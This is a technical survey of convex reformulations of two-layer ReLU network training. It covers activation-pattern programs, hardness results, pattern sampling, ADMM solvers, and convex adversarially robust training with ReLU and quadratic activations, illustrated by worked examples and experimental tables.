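Doubling a neuron's hidden weights $u$ and halving its output weight $a$ leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the weight decay. Since $\tfrac12(\|u\|_2^2 + a^2) \ge |a|\,\|u\|_2$, with equality when $|a| = \|u\|_2$, the smallest weight decay that rescaling can achieve is $\beta|a|\,\|u\|_2$. We can therefore require $\|u_j\|_2 \le 1$ and replace the weight decay with the penalty $\beta\sum_j|a_j|$.

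The dual has one multiplier for each data point. Write $f$ for the vector of predictions. For any $\lambda$,

$$\tfrac12\|f-y\|_2^2 \ge \lambda^\top(y-f) - \tfrac12\|\lambda\|_2^2,$$

because the difference between the two sides is half the square of $\|f-y+\lambda\|_2$. Adding the penalty shows that the training loss is at least

$$\lambda^\top y - \tfrac12\|\lambda\|_2^2 + \sum_j\big(\beta|a_j| - a_j\lambda^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Xu_j)\big).$$

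The sum cannot be negative if $|\lambda^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Xu)| \le \beta$ for every possible neuron. The best bound of this kind is the dual problem

$$\max_\lambda\; \lambda^\top y - \tfrac12\|\lambda\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\lambda^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Xu)| \le \beta \ \text{ for all } \|u\|_2 \le 1.$$

This is a robust optimization problem in which $\lambda$ is the decision variable, the unit ball is the uncertainty set, and each possible neuron $u$ is a scenario. The constraint is linear in $\lambda$ but not concave in $u$, so the usual reformulation does not apply directly.

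### One convex problem for each activation pattern

Only the neuron's outputs on the $n$ data points matter, and there are finitely many ways to switch a neuron on or off across those points. Pilanci and Ergen list every activation pattern that some $u$ produces and write pattern $i$ as a diagonal matrix $D_i$, with a 1 for each data point that switches the neuron on and a 0 for the rest. Neurons with this pattern satisfy $(2D_i - I)Xu \ge 0$, and for them $\mathrm{ReLU}(Xu) = D_iXu$, which is linear in $u$.

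For each pattern, the worst case is now the maximum of a linear function over a convex set, so the argument for robust counterparts applies. The constraint $\lambda^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Xu) \le \beta$ holds for every neuron with pattern $i$ if and only if some vector $\mu_i \ge 0$ satisfies

$$\|X^\top D_i\lambda + X^\top(2D_i - I)\mu_i\|_2 \le \beta.$$

The same condition with $-\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$ covers the other side of the absolute value. With $P$ patterns, the dual becomes an SOCP with $2P$ such constraints. Setting all its variables to zero satisfies these constraints strictly because $\beta > 0$, so strong duality holds and taking the dual again preserves the optimal value.

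Attach a vector $v_i$ to the constraint for $\lambda$ and $w_i$ to the one for $-\lambda$. Maximizing over $\mu_i \ge 0$ produces sign constraints on these vectors, and maximizing over $\lambda$ restores the squared loss. The result is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{v_i,\,w_i}\;\; & \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i - w_i) - y\Big\|_2^2 + \beta\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\|_2 + \|w_i\|_2\big)\\ \text{subject to}\;\; & (2D_i - I)Xv_i \ge 0, \quad (2D_i - I)Xw_i \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } i.\end{aligned}$$

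The penalty is a group norm. It adds up the lengths of whole vectors without squaring them, which tends to make many of the vectors exactly zero. Each nonzero vector gives one neuron:

$$(u,a) = \Big(\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}},\ \sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}\Big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (u,a) = \Big(\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\|w_i\|_2}},\ -\sqrt{\|w_i\|_2}\Big).$$

We can also check the equivalence without duality. Suppose several neurons have the same pattern and positive output weights. The sum of their vectors $a_ju_j$ satisfies the same sign constraints and gives the same predictions on the data. By the triangle inequality, the length of this sum is at most the sum of their lengths. Every network therefore corresponds to a feasible point of the convex program with no higher loss, and the formula above converts a solution back into a network.

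The theorem holds for any convex loss, but it requires weight decay and at least as many neurons as there are nonzero vectors in an optimal solution of the convex program. By Carathéodory's theorem on convex hulls, some optimal solution has at most $n+1$ nonzero vectors. For a narrower network, the program still gives a lower bound on the training loss.

### Two points on a line

Take the inputs $x = -1$ and $x = 2$ with labels 6 and $-3$, no bias, and $\beta = 2$. A neuron with a positive weight is on only at $x = 2$, and one with a negative weight is on only at $x = -1$. The patterns are therefore $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. (If an input of exactly zero counts as on, $u = 0$ gives a third pattern, $(1,1)$, but no other neuron has it and it contributes nothing.) The program is

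$$\min\; \tfrac12\big(w_2 - v_2 - 6\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(2v_1 - 2w_1 + 3\big)^2 + 2\big(|v_1| + |w_1| + |v_2| + |w_2|\big),$$

with $v_1, w_1 \ge 0$ and $v_2, w_2 \le 0$. Its solution is $v_2 = -4$ and $w_1 = 1$, with the other two variables zero, and its value is $12.5$. The formula turns this into two neurons,

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

which predict 4 and $-2$. The predictions fall short of the labels because of the weight decay.

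The dual proves that no network of any width has a lower loss than this one. The dual's infinitely many constraints reduce to $|\lambda_1| \le 2$ and $|2\lambda_2| \le 2$. The point $\lambda = (2,-1)$ satisfies both and gives the lower bound $12 + 3 - 2.5 = 12.5$, which equals this network's loss.

Gradient descent can fail to find this solution. Suppose it starts with two neurons that both have $u = 1/\sqrt2$ and $a = -1/\sqrt2$. Together they predict $-2$ at $x = 2$, which is the best trade-off for that point, and both are inactive at $x = -1$, so the first label has no effect on the gradient. This starting point is a local minimum with a loss of $20.5$. Width also matters in this example, because the best network with a single neuron has a loss of $14.5$, which gives a duality gap of 2.

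### The number of patterns

If $X$ has rank $r$, the number of patterns is at most

$$P \le 2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k} \le 2r\Big(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\Big)^r.$$

For the two points on a line, $r = 1$ and the first bound is 2. For 100 points in ten dimensions, it is about 3.8 trillion. The program has $2dP$ variables, and Pilanci and Ergen bound the time of an interior-point solver by a constant times $d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r}$. This is polynomial in $n$ for a fixed rank but exponential in the rank. In the best earlier exact method, a brute-force search, the exponent of $n$ also grew with the number of neurons. The new exponent can still be large, and is 27 for a convolutional network with $3\times3$ filters, which have nine weights each.

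Pilanci and Ergen argue that the exponential dependence on the rank is unavoidable unless P equals NP, citing *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018). But that paper proves hardness for a different problem. Froese and Hertrich (2023) explain in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* that the proof is for training a network with two hidden neurons and another ReLU at the output to zero error.

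Wang and Pilanci (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, proved hardness for wide networks with weight decay. If every label is $+1$ and $\lambda \ge 0$, the left side of the dual constraint is

$$\max_{\|u\|_2\le1}\lambda^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Xu) = \max_{z\in[0,1]^n}\Big\|\sum_i z_i\lambda_ix_i\Big\|_2.$$

The right-hand side maximizes a convex function over a box, as do the intractable robust constraints discussed earlier. Wang and Pilanci relate this problem to MAXCUT and conclude that finding a network whose loss is within about 0.6% of the optimum is NP-hard.

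Training is much easier when inputs in the same class never have a negative inner product and inputs in different classes never have a positive one. Wang and Pilanci show that two neurons are then enough and that a small convex program finds them. The two points on a line have this property if the signs of their labels define the classes. If only the condition on different classes holds, a randomized algorithm based on an SDP comes within a factor of $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.253$ of the optimum for the hinge loss. This factor is the square root of the constant $\pi/2$ for quadratic constraints over a box, because the constraint here bounds a length instead of its square.

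Froese and Hertrich prove that, even for points in the plane, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with a given number of neurons can fit a set of labels exactly. This is consistent with the convex program's polynomial running time for fixed rank, because their problem has no weight decay and limits the network to fewer than $n$ neurons. With $n$ or more neurons, a network can fit any labels, as long as identical inputs have identical labels. For wide networks, the difficult part is therefore finding the best trade-off between a good fit and small weights.

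*The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) shows that, even for a single neuron without weight decay, the exponent of $n$ in the training time must grow in proportion to the dimension $d$, assuming that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

### Sampling the patterns

Pilanci and Ergen suggest using only a random sample of patterns. We draw a random Gaussian vector $g$, record which inputs satisfy $x_k^\top g \ge 0$, and repeat. Leaving out a pattern sets its $v_i$ and $w_i$ to zero, so the solution still gives a valid network, but its loss may be above the optimum. In the two-point example, sampling only the pattern $(0,1)$ gives a loss of $20.5$, the same as the local minimum where gradient descent stalled. Three random draws miss one of the two patterns a quarter of the time.

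How many samples are enough? Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, proved a bound with two tolerances, $\psi$ and $\xi$. If the number of sampled patterns is at least

$$\min\Big\{\frac{n+1}{\psi\xi} - 1,\ \frac{2}{\xi}\big(n + 1 - \log\psi\big)\Big\},$$

then with probability at least $1-\xi$, one more random pattern has at most a probability $\psi$ of lowering the loss. With 100 data points and both tolerances at $0.1$, about 2,070 patterns are enough, whatever the rank.

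The theorem limits how often adding another pattern would lower the loss, but not the size of the reduction. A pattern that few random vectors produce could still lower the loss considerably. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly bound the gap to the exact optimum, but they argue that it should not be too large.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on 40 random points in the plane, with 15 runs for each number of patterns. With 128 patterns, the runs reached nearly the same loss, and adding more barely lowered it. The theorem gives little assurance at this size, because 128 patterns correspond to $\psi\xi = 0.318$, or about $0.56$ for each tolerance if the two are equal. They compare the 128 patterns with an upper limit of 11,239, which comes from the looser of the two formulas for $P$. The tighter formula, the sum of binomials, allows at most 80 patterns without a bias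 and 1,562 with one.

Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, bound the gap only for random data. They assume that the entries of $X$ are independent Gaussian variables, that $n/d$ is a constant $c \ge 1$, and that $d$ is large. With enough sampled patterns, the loss is, with high probability, at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log 2n}$ times the optimum.

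Their proof first drops the sign constraints, which leaves an easier problem with one free vector per pattern. It then writes each of these vectors as a difference $v_i - w_i$, where $v_i$ and $w_i$ both satisfy the constraints. This does not change the predictions, but it can increase the penalty by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log 2n}$.

The required network width is a multiple of the larger of two numbers, the number of neurons in the exact solution and $320(\sqrt c+1)^2\log(n/\delta)$, where $\delta$ controls the probability of failure. For 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions and $\delta = 0.01$, the second number is about 14,700, far more than the 1,001 neurons that an exact solution might need. In practice, far fewer neurons can be enough. In an experiment with 300 points in ten dimensions, where the exact program has roughly $30^{10}$ variables, about 30 neurons gave a loss close to the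 best.

Kim and Pilanci also use the convex program to explain why gradient descent often works. When training stops at a stationary point, the network is an optimal solution of the convex program restricted to the patterns of its own neurons, as in the two-point example. Random initialization gives the neurons a random sample of patterns. If fewer than half of these patterns change during training, and the ones that change are a random selection, the same $\sqrt{\log 2n}$ guarantee holds for gradient descent on Gaussian data.

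### Experiments and the ADMM solver

In their first experiments, Pilanci and Ergen solved small problems with a general-purpose solver. On a dataset of five points on a line, gradient descent got stuck in local minima when the network had eight neurons, but more runs reached the optimum as the width grew. Gradient descent took 421 seconds, while the convex program took 1.2 seconds.

They also trained networks to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10, using 106 images reduced to 100 dimensions. Gradient descent reached a test accuracy of 62.75%. The convex program reached 66.80% when its patterns included those of the network that gradient descent had already found. With patterns based on the network's random starting weights, which don't require running gradient descent first, it reached only about 60%.

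Interior-point solvers are too slow for larger data sets, so Bai and colleagues used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Like Lagrangian decomposition for verifiers, this method makes copies of the variables and uses multipliers to bring the copies into agreement. One copy appears in the loss, another in the group norm, and a third set of variables holds the values that must be nonnegative. Each iteration has three steps:

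1. Solve a linear system to update the copy in the loss. For the squared loss, the matrix never changes, so the solver factors it only once.
2. Shorten each vector in the group-norm copy by a fixed amount, or set it to zero if it is shorter than that, and replace negative values in the third set by zero.
3. Change the multipliers in proportion to the remaining disagreement.

With $P$ sampled patterns, an iteration takes time proportional to $nP + d^2P^2$, whereas each interior-point step takes cubic time. The following table gives average results for separating the digits 2 and 8 in MNIST, with 11,809 training images of 784 pixels each and 24 sampled patterns.

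| Loss function | Method | Test accuracy | Training loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | gradient descent | 98.86% | 422.4 | 74 s |
| Squared | interior-point solver | 70.99% | 1.1 | 14,879 s |
| Squared | ADMM, 10 iterations | 98.90% | 223.2 | 802 s |
| Cross-entropy | gradient descent | 98.91% | 437.6 | 62 s |
| Cross-entropy | interior-point solver | 98.21% | 1.0 | 14,217 s |
| Cross-entropy | ADMM, 34 iterations | 98.89% | 310.3 | 556 s |

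ADMM converges to the optimum if it runs long enough, but Bai and colleagues stopped it far from the optimum. The interior-point solver came much closer but produced worse classifiers, which they attribute to overfitting. ADMM's good accuracy is therefore not evidence that global optimization helps on new data. Stopping early may have acted as extra regularization, and stronger weight decay might have helped the exact solution.

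Mishkin et al., in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, simplified the problem by dropping the sign constraints. The result is a "gated ReLU" network, in which a fixed pattern switches each neuron on or off independently of its trained weights. Without weight decay, training this network is equivalent to training the ReLU network. Their solvers were faster than gradient descent and commercial interior-point software, and they applied the solvers to MNIST and CIFAR-10.

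Restricting the weights can also reduce the number of patterns. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that most weights are zero. If each neuron may use only two of ten inputs, there are 45 possible pairs. For each pair, 100 data points have at most 200 patterns, so the total is at most 9,000 instead of 3.8 trillion.

*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) instead changes the penalty to control how fast the network's output can change. Its convex program allows several neurons to share an activation pattern. Under weight decay, allowing this makes little difference because merging neurons with the same pattern never increases the loss.

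### Deeper networks and larger models

The method extends to some deeper networks, but the number of patterns grows further. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives a program for three-layer convolutional networks with separate variables for each combination of a first-layer and a second-layer pattern. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) trained deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary training, but it used an approximate program without the sign constraints.

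Other reformulations avoid listing patterns but remain intractable. In *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024) write the training of an infinitely wide network as a linear problem over completely positive matrices, which are sums of terms $zz^\top$ where $z$ has no negative entries. The set of these matrices is convex, but optimizing over it is NP-hard, so they relax the problem to an SDP. *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs* (2020) shows a similar structure in networks with several outputs. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) extends completely positive formulations to networks of any depth, but it does not make exact training possible in polynomial time either.

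Changing the activation function can avoid the exponential growth in computation. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) describes a result by Bartan and Pilanci for neurons that compute $0.09z^2 + 0.5z + 0.47$, a quadratic approximation of the ReLU. Such a neuron's output is linear in the products of its weights, so an SDP over these products does not need activation patterns. If each neuron's hidden weight vector has length 1 and the penalty is on $|a_j|$, the SDP is exact for networks with at least $2(d+1)$ neurons.

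Recent work has scaled the sampled program for ReLU networks to data as large as ImageNet. *CRONOS* (Feng, Frangella and Pilanci) solves it with a version of ADMM developed for GPUs. The authors also train deeper networks by alternating between solving the convex program and updating the remaining weights, but their proof of convergence to a global optimum covers only the convex program.

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, used this solver to train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They keep the language model's weights fixed and add a two-layer network that scores its answers. ADMM first trains both layers of this network, and a convex logistic regression then adjusts the output weights. The method ran on one consumer graphics card with models of up to eight billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B).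 In the most favorable case, it needed about 17.6% of the computation of direct preference optimization, a standard method that adjusts the language model itself.

The optimality guarantee covers only the added network, and sampling patterns weakens it. Feng and Pilanci call the loss from sampling negligible and cite Kim and Pilanci, but Kim and Pilanci's theorem assumes Gaussian data and allows a gap that grows with $\sqrt{\log 2n}$. The internal features of a language model may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

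## Does convex training stay exact when the inputs are attacked?

The convex program in the previous section fixes which data points switch each neuron on, so every prediction on the training data is linear in the program's variables. An adversary who moves the data points can switch neurons on or off, and the program then computes the wrong loss. The known remedy for ReLU networks gives only an upper bound on the best robust loss, but a different convex program is exact for networks with a quadratic activation function.

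### Patterns that hold over the whole ball

*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) gives a robust version of the convex program for the hinge and squared losses. Bai and colleagues later added binary cross-entropy. They want to solve the usual min-max problem with weight decay, in which an adversary moves each data point $x_k$ by some $\delta_k$ with $\|\delta_k\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$.

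Write $d_{ik} = 1$ if pattern $i$ is on at $x_k$, and $d_{ik} = 0$ otherwise. The original program requires $(2d_{ik}-1)\,x_k^\top v_i \ge 0$, so that a neuron with weights $v_i$ really has pattern $i$ on the data. The robust version requires this at every point of the ball:

$$(2d_{ik}-1)\,(x_k+\delta)^\top v_i \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

This constraint is linear in $\delta$, so the dual norm gives its worst case, and the robust counterpart is

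$$(2d_{ik}-1)\,x_k^\top v_i \ge \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1.$$

The vectors $w_i$, which describe neurons with negative output weights, must satisfy the same condition. No neuron can now switch anywhere in the ball around $x_k$, so the network is linear there, with gradient

$$\theta_k = \sum_i d_{ik}(v_i - w_i).$$

The adversary therefore faces a linear classifier in each ball and can lower the margin $y_k x_k^\top\theta_k$ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1$. For the hinge loss, the complete program is

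$$\begin{aligned}\min_{v_i,\,w_i}\;\; & \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \max\big(1 - y_kx_k^\top\theta_k + \varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1,\; 0\big) + \beta\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|_2 + \|w_i\|_2\big)\\ \text{subject to}\;\; & (2D_i - I)Xv_i \ge \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1, \quad (2D_i - I)Xw_i \ge \varepsilon\|w_i\|_1 \quad\text{for all } i.\end{aligned}$$

It is convex because each $\theta_k$ is linear in the variables. For a ball in another norm, the dual of that norm replaces both $\ell_1$ norms.

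The other two losses work in the same way, because each depends on $\delta_k$ only through the single number $\theta_k^\top\delta_k$. With the squared loss, the worst error at point $k$ is $|x_k^\top\theta_k - y_k| + \varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1$. The program bounds this error by a variable $z_k$ and minimizes a number $a$ subject to

$$\big\|(z_1,\dots,z_n,\,2a-\tfrac14)\big\|_2 \le 2a+\tfrac14,$$

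which is a second-order cone constraint equivalent to $\tfrac12\sum_k z_k^2 \le a$. With binary cross-entropy, the loss at a point with margin $m_k$ becomes $\log\big(1+e^{-2(m_k-\varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1)}\big)$. (The published program has the sign of the margin reversed, but the proof has it right.)

### An upper bound on the robust loss

Bai and colleagues prove only an upper bound. For any convex loss and any convex set of perturbations, the convex program's optimum is at least that of the nonconvex min-max problem, provided that the network has a neuron for each nonzero vector in the program's solution. The solution gives a network whose worst-case loss on the training data equals the program's value, but another network may have a lower one.

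A network can achieve a lower robust loss than the program's optimum only if it has an unstable neuron, meaning one that switches inside a training ball. If a network has no unstable neurons, its neurons satisfy the new constraints. We can then merge neurons with the same pattern and output sign, as in the program without an adversary, because the triangle inequality also holds for the $\ell_1$ norm. The program's optimum is therefore the lowest robust loss among all sufficiently wide networks without unstable neurons. It equals the min-max optimum exactly when some best robust network has no unstable neurons.

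The methods based on an LP or SDP relaxation also minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but their bound is loose for a different reason. A relaxation gives the adversary extra options, such as neuron outputs that no input produces, and leaves the weights unrestricted, so training remains nonconvex. Convex training restricts the weights instead and gives the adversary only its real options. This restriction makes training convex and the worst-case loss exact for every network that satisfies it.

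Bai and colleagues also include patterns that appear only after the adversary has moved the data, which could raise the number of patterns to as many as $2^n$. These extra patterns cannot help, because if $v_i$ is not zero, the constraint makes $(2d_{ik}-1)\,x_k^\top v_i$ strictly positive at every data point, so pattern $i$ is also the pattern of $v_i$ on the unperturbed data. In practice, Bai and colleagues sample the patterns, as in ordinary convex training, and the sampled program still gives a valid upper bound.

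### The two points on a line

Take the inputs $x=-1$ and $x=2$ again, without a bias, and keep only the signs of their labels, so that $-1$ belongs to the positive class and $2$ to the negative class. The useful networks have the form

$$f(x) = p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad p, s \ge 0.$$

For a neuron with vector $v$, the constraint is $|v| \ge \varepsilon|v|$ at the first point and $2|v| \ge \varepsilon|v|$ at the second.

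At radius $0.5$, both hold for every $v$ with the right sign, so the patterns survive. The program minimizes

$$\tfrac12\max(1-0.5p,\,0) + \tfrac12\max(1-1.5s,\,0) + \beta(p+s).$$

For $\beta = 0.03$, the solution is $p = 2$ and $s = \tfrac23$, with value $0.08$. The margin is 1 at $x=-0.5$ and $x=1.5$, the worst points of the two balls. The bound is exact because a neuron without a bias switches only at zero, which is in neither ball.

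At radius $1.5$, the ball around $-1$ extends to $0.5$ and crosses the kink. The first constraint becomes $|v| \ge 1.5|v|$, which only $v = 0$ satisfies. This rules out both neurons, including $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which stays on throughout the ball around $2$ but also switches on near the right end of the ball around $-1$. The program returns the zero network, with value $1$. No network does better, because the two balls meet at $0.5$, where the losses for the two labels add up to at least $2$ whatever the network outputs.

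At radius $1.2$ the balls no longer meet, but the first one still contains zero, so the program again returns 1. The network $f(x) = -1.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has a worst-case loss of $1.25$ at the first point and 0 at the second. Its robust objective, including the penalty, is $0.6625$, which is lower than the program's value, so there is a gap.

We cannot drop the pattern constraint to admit this network, because the program would then treat the neuron as off throughout the ball around $-1$ and give an objective value of $0.5375$, which is lower than the network's true robust objective. A bias would help, since a neuron could then switch at a point between $0.2$ and $0.8$, outside both balls. In higher dimensions, the hyperplane on which a neuron switches has to miss the ball around every training point, which becomes harder as the balls and the data set grow.

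### Experiments with the ReLU program

In their main experiment, Bai and colleagues classify CIFAR-10 images as birds or ships. They use 600 images, each reduced to 147 dimensions, and sample 36 patterns, which allows at most 72 neurons. The radius is $\varepsilon = 10$, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. They attack the test images with 40 steps of PGD and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in a single step. The table gives averages over seven runs.

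| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent, no adversary | 79.6% | 47.1% | 45.6% | 0.315 |
| convex program, no adversary | 81.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.007 |
| gradient descent on FGSM attacks | 75.3% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 0.837 |
| gradient descent on PGD attacks | 76.6% | 62.5% | 62.4% | 0.822 |
| robust convex program | 78.4% | 67.0% | 66.8% | 0.651 |

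In training without an adversary, the convex program reached a far lower training loss than gradient descent, but almost every attack on the resulting network succeeded. Finding a better optimum of the ordinary loss therefore does not protect a network against attacks.

The last column shows that gradient descent missed a better network. The robust objective of the convex program's network is guaranteed to be at most $0.651$. The $0.822$ for gradient descent's network is a lower bound, because PGD may have missed worse perturbations.

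The same bound of $0.651$ on the average worst-case hinge loss also certifies at least 34.9% of the training images, because any image that the adversary can push to a margin of zero or below has a worst-case loss of at least 1. The program gives no guarantee for test images, because a neuron may switch inside the ball around an image that was not in the training set. The test accuracies under attack are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The paper reports no certified accuracy, although an exact verifier could probably have settled most of the test images for a network with at most 72 neurons.

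Bai and colleagues also trained networks on this task with the LP dual of Wong and Kolter and with the gradient SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues. Accuracy under PGD was 58.7% with the LP and 40.5% with the SDP. They conclude that these relaxations can be extremely loose. But both methods are designed for certified accuracy, which a PGD attack does not measure, and the SDP training failed when Bai and colleagues increased the weight on its robustness term.

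The medical data set Mammographic Masses shows how much the pattern constraint can exclude. It has 581 training points with five features, and the radius was $0.12$ after rescaling. Training on PGD attacks reached an objective of $0.696$, while the robust convex program reached only $0.966$, close to the 1 that the zero network would score. This is probably because few hyperplanes can miss all 581 boxes in five dimensions, although sampling only 120 patterns may also have contributed. The two classifiers were still about equally good. The convex program's network had 80.0% clean accuracy and 75.7% under PGD, compared with 81.4% and 74.0% for PGD training. It took 38 seconds to train, compared with 143 for PGD training.

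Bai and colleagues ran two smaller tests on the training balls. In the first, on 34 points in the plane with a radius of $0.08$, the robust program found a boundary that separated all the boxes around the points, while the boundary from PGD training cut through one box. When the penalty was too strong, both boundaries became smoother and resembled those of ordinary training. In the second, they plotted the program's loss and the network's actual loss around one training point. The two losses agreed everywhere inside the ball, as the constraint guarantees, and differed outside it.

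### Polynomial activations and the S-lemma

Kuelbs and colleagues avoid activation patterns by replacing the ReLU with the quadratic approximation from the previous section, $\sigma(z) = az^2 + bz + c$. As before, each hidden weight vector $u_j$ has length 1 and the penalty on the output weights $\alpha_j$ is $\beta\sum_j|\alpha_j|$. The adversary moves each input by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$.

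The first step is to describe the network by two matrices. One collects the neurons with positive output weights,

$$Z = \sum_{\alpha_j>0}\alpha_j\begin{pmatrix}u_j\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_j\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} = \begin{pmatrix}Z_1 & Z_2\\ Z_2^\top & Z_4\end{pmatrix},$$

and $Z'$ collects the others in the same way, with $|\alpha_j|$ in place of $\alpha_j$. Since every $u_j$ has length 1, the trace of $Z_1$ equals the number $Z_4$. Writing $\tilde Z = Z - Z'$, the output is

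$$f(x) = a\,x^\top\tilde Z_1x + b\,\tilde Z_2^\top x + c\,\tilde Z_4.$$

This is quadratic in the input but linear in the matrices, and the penalty is $\beta(Z_4+Z_4')$.

The second step handles the adversary. Let $t_k$ be a lower bound on the margin $y_kf(x_k+\delta)$ over the ball. Finding the best such bound means minimizing a quadratic function, often a nonconvex one, over a single ball. This is the case in which the S-lemma is exact. The number $t_k$ is a valid bound if and only if some $\lambda_k \ge 0$ satisfies

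$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_kI + y_ka\tilde Z_1 & y_k\big(a\tilde Z_1x_k + \tfrac b2\tilde Z_2\big)\\ \ast & y_kf(x_k) - \lambda_kr^2 - t_k\end{pmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

where $\ast$ stands for the transpose of the opposite block. Every entry is linear in $\tilde Z$, $\lambda_k$ and $t_k$ together, so the training problem is an SDP: minimize a convex loss of the $t_k$ plus the penalty, subject to one such constraint for each data point, $Z, Z' \succeq 0$ and the two trace conditions. The loss must not increase as the margins grow. The solver then gains nothing by choosing a $t_k$ below the true worst case.

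It remains to show that the SDP and the nonconvex min-max problem have the same optimal value. Kuelbs and colleagues first prove that the SDP's optimum is no higher, by taking the dual of the min-max problem and using the S-lemma again. As in the ReLU case, the dual has a constraint for every neuron that the network might contain, requiring a certain function of $u$ to stay between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. With ReLUs, this function had a different formula for each activation pattern, but here it is a single quadratic on the sphere $\|u\|_2 = 1$, so a version of the S-lemma for equality constraints turns each of the two bounds into a matrix inequality with one multiplier. Taking the dual once more gives the SDP, with the two trace conditions replacing the two multipliers.

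To show that the SDP's optimum is also no lower, the proof converts the SDP's solution back into an actual network, using a decomposition procedure by Bartan and Pilanci. The procedure splits any $Z \succeq 0$ that meets the trace condition into terms that each meet it separately, and each term is a neuron with a weight vector of length 1. The earlier rotation argument for the S-lemma also produces such a split.

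The theorem therefore states an equality if the number of neurons is at least the sum of the ranks of the optimal $Z$ and $Z'$. The result depends on the attacks being confined to a Euclidean ball. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is an intersection of strips, for which the S-lemma is not exact.

Kuelbs and colleagues prove no comparable result for ReLU networks. They restate the program of Bai and colleagues for general $\ell_p$ balls and replace its pattern constraints with a penalty, so that standard software can train on large data sets. They report that violations remain negligible when training starts from zero. But with the penalty, the training objective is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Even a penalty of zero would not restore the guarantee, because the penalty adds the slack of $v_i$ and $w_i$ before checking the sign, so slack in one vector can offset a violation by the other.

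### Experiments with polynomial networks

Kuelbs and colleagues solved the SDP for two small data sets and attacked the networks with FGSM. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, robust training with $r = 1.5$ and ordinary convex training both gave 99.3% clean accuracy and 86.4% under attacks of size $0.5$. Under attacks of size $0.9$, the robust network had 76.4% accuracy and the ordinary one had 15.0%. The data set has nine features, so an attack that moves each by more than $0.5$ lands outside the ball that training covered. On the Ionosphere radar data, robust training with $r = 1.45$ lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 80.3% and raised accuracy under attacks of size $0.25$ from 52.1% to 64.8%.

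These accuracies come from a one-step attack and certify nothing, but a polynomial network permits an exact certificate for any input, including test inputs. The distance from a correctly classified $x$ to the decision boundary is the smallest $\|x-z\|_2$ among points $z$ with $yf(z) \le 0$. This problem has a single quadratic constraint, so the S-lemma applies a third time. The squared distance is the largest $s$ for which some $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies

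$$\|x-z\|_2^2 - s + \lambda\,yf(z) \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } z,$$

which is an SDP with only two variables. On the breast cancer data, the average distance grew as $r$ increased to about $1.5$, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%. Above $r = 2.3$, the balls around points of different classes overlapped so much that the network predicted only the majority class. The paper gives the average distance and not the share of test inputs beyond a given radius, which would have been a certified accuracy.

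The largest experiment starts from a deep image model, ResNet-18, already trained on CIFAR-10. Kuelbs and colleagues replaced its last two layers with a two-layer network and trained only that part, using either all the training images or a random 1% (500 images). For comparison, they trained a whole ResNet-18 with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for weights that can change slightly with little increase in the loss.

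| Last two layers | Training images | Clean | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | all | 94.0% | 38.6% | 17.0% |
| sharpness-aware, whole model | all | 92.8% | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| robust ReLU program | all | 92.0% | 67.6% | 40.1% |
| robust ReLU program | 1% | 93.5% | 38.9% | 16.8% |
| robust polynomial program | 1% | 93.4% | 55.8% | 30.8% |

The polynomial network did much better than the ReLU network when data were scarce. Kuelbs and colleagues attribute this to its limited flexibility, which prevents overfitting.

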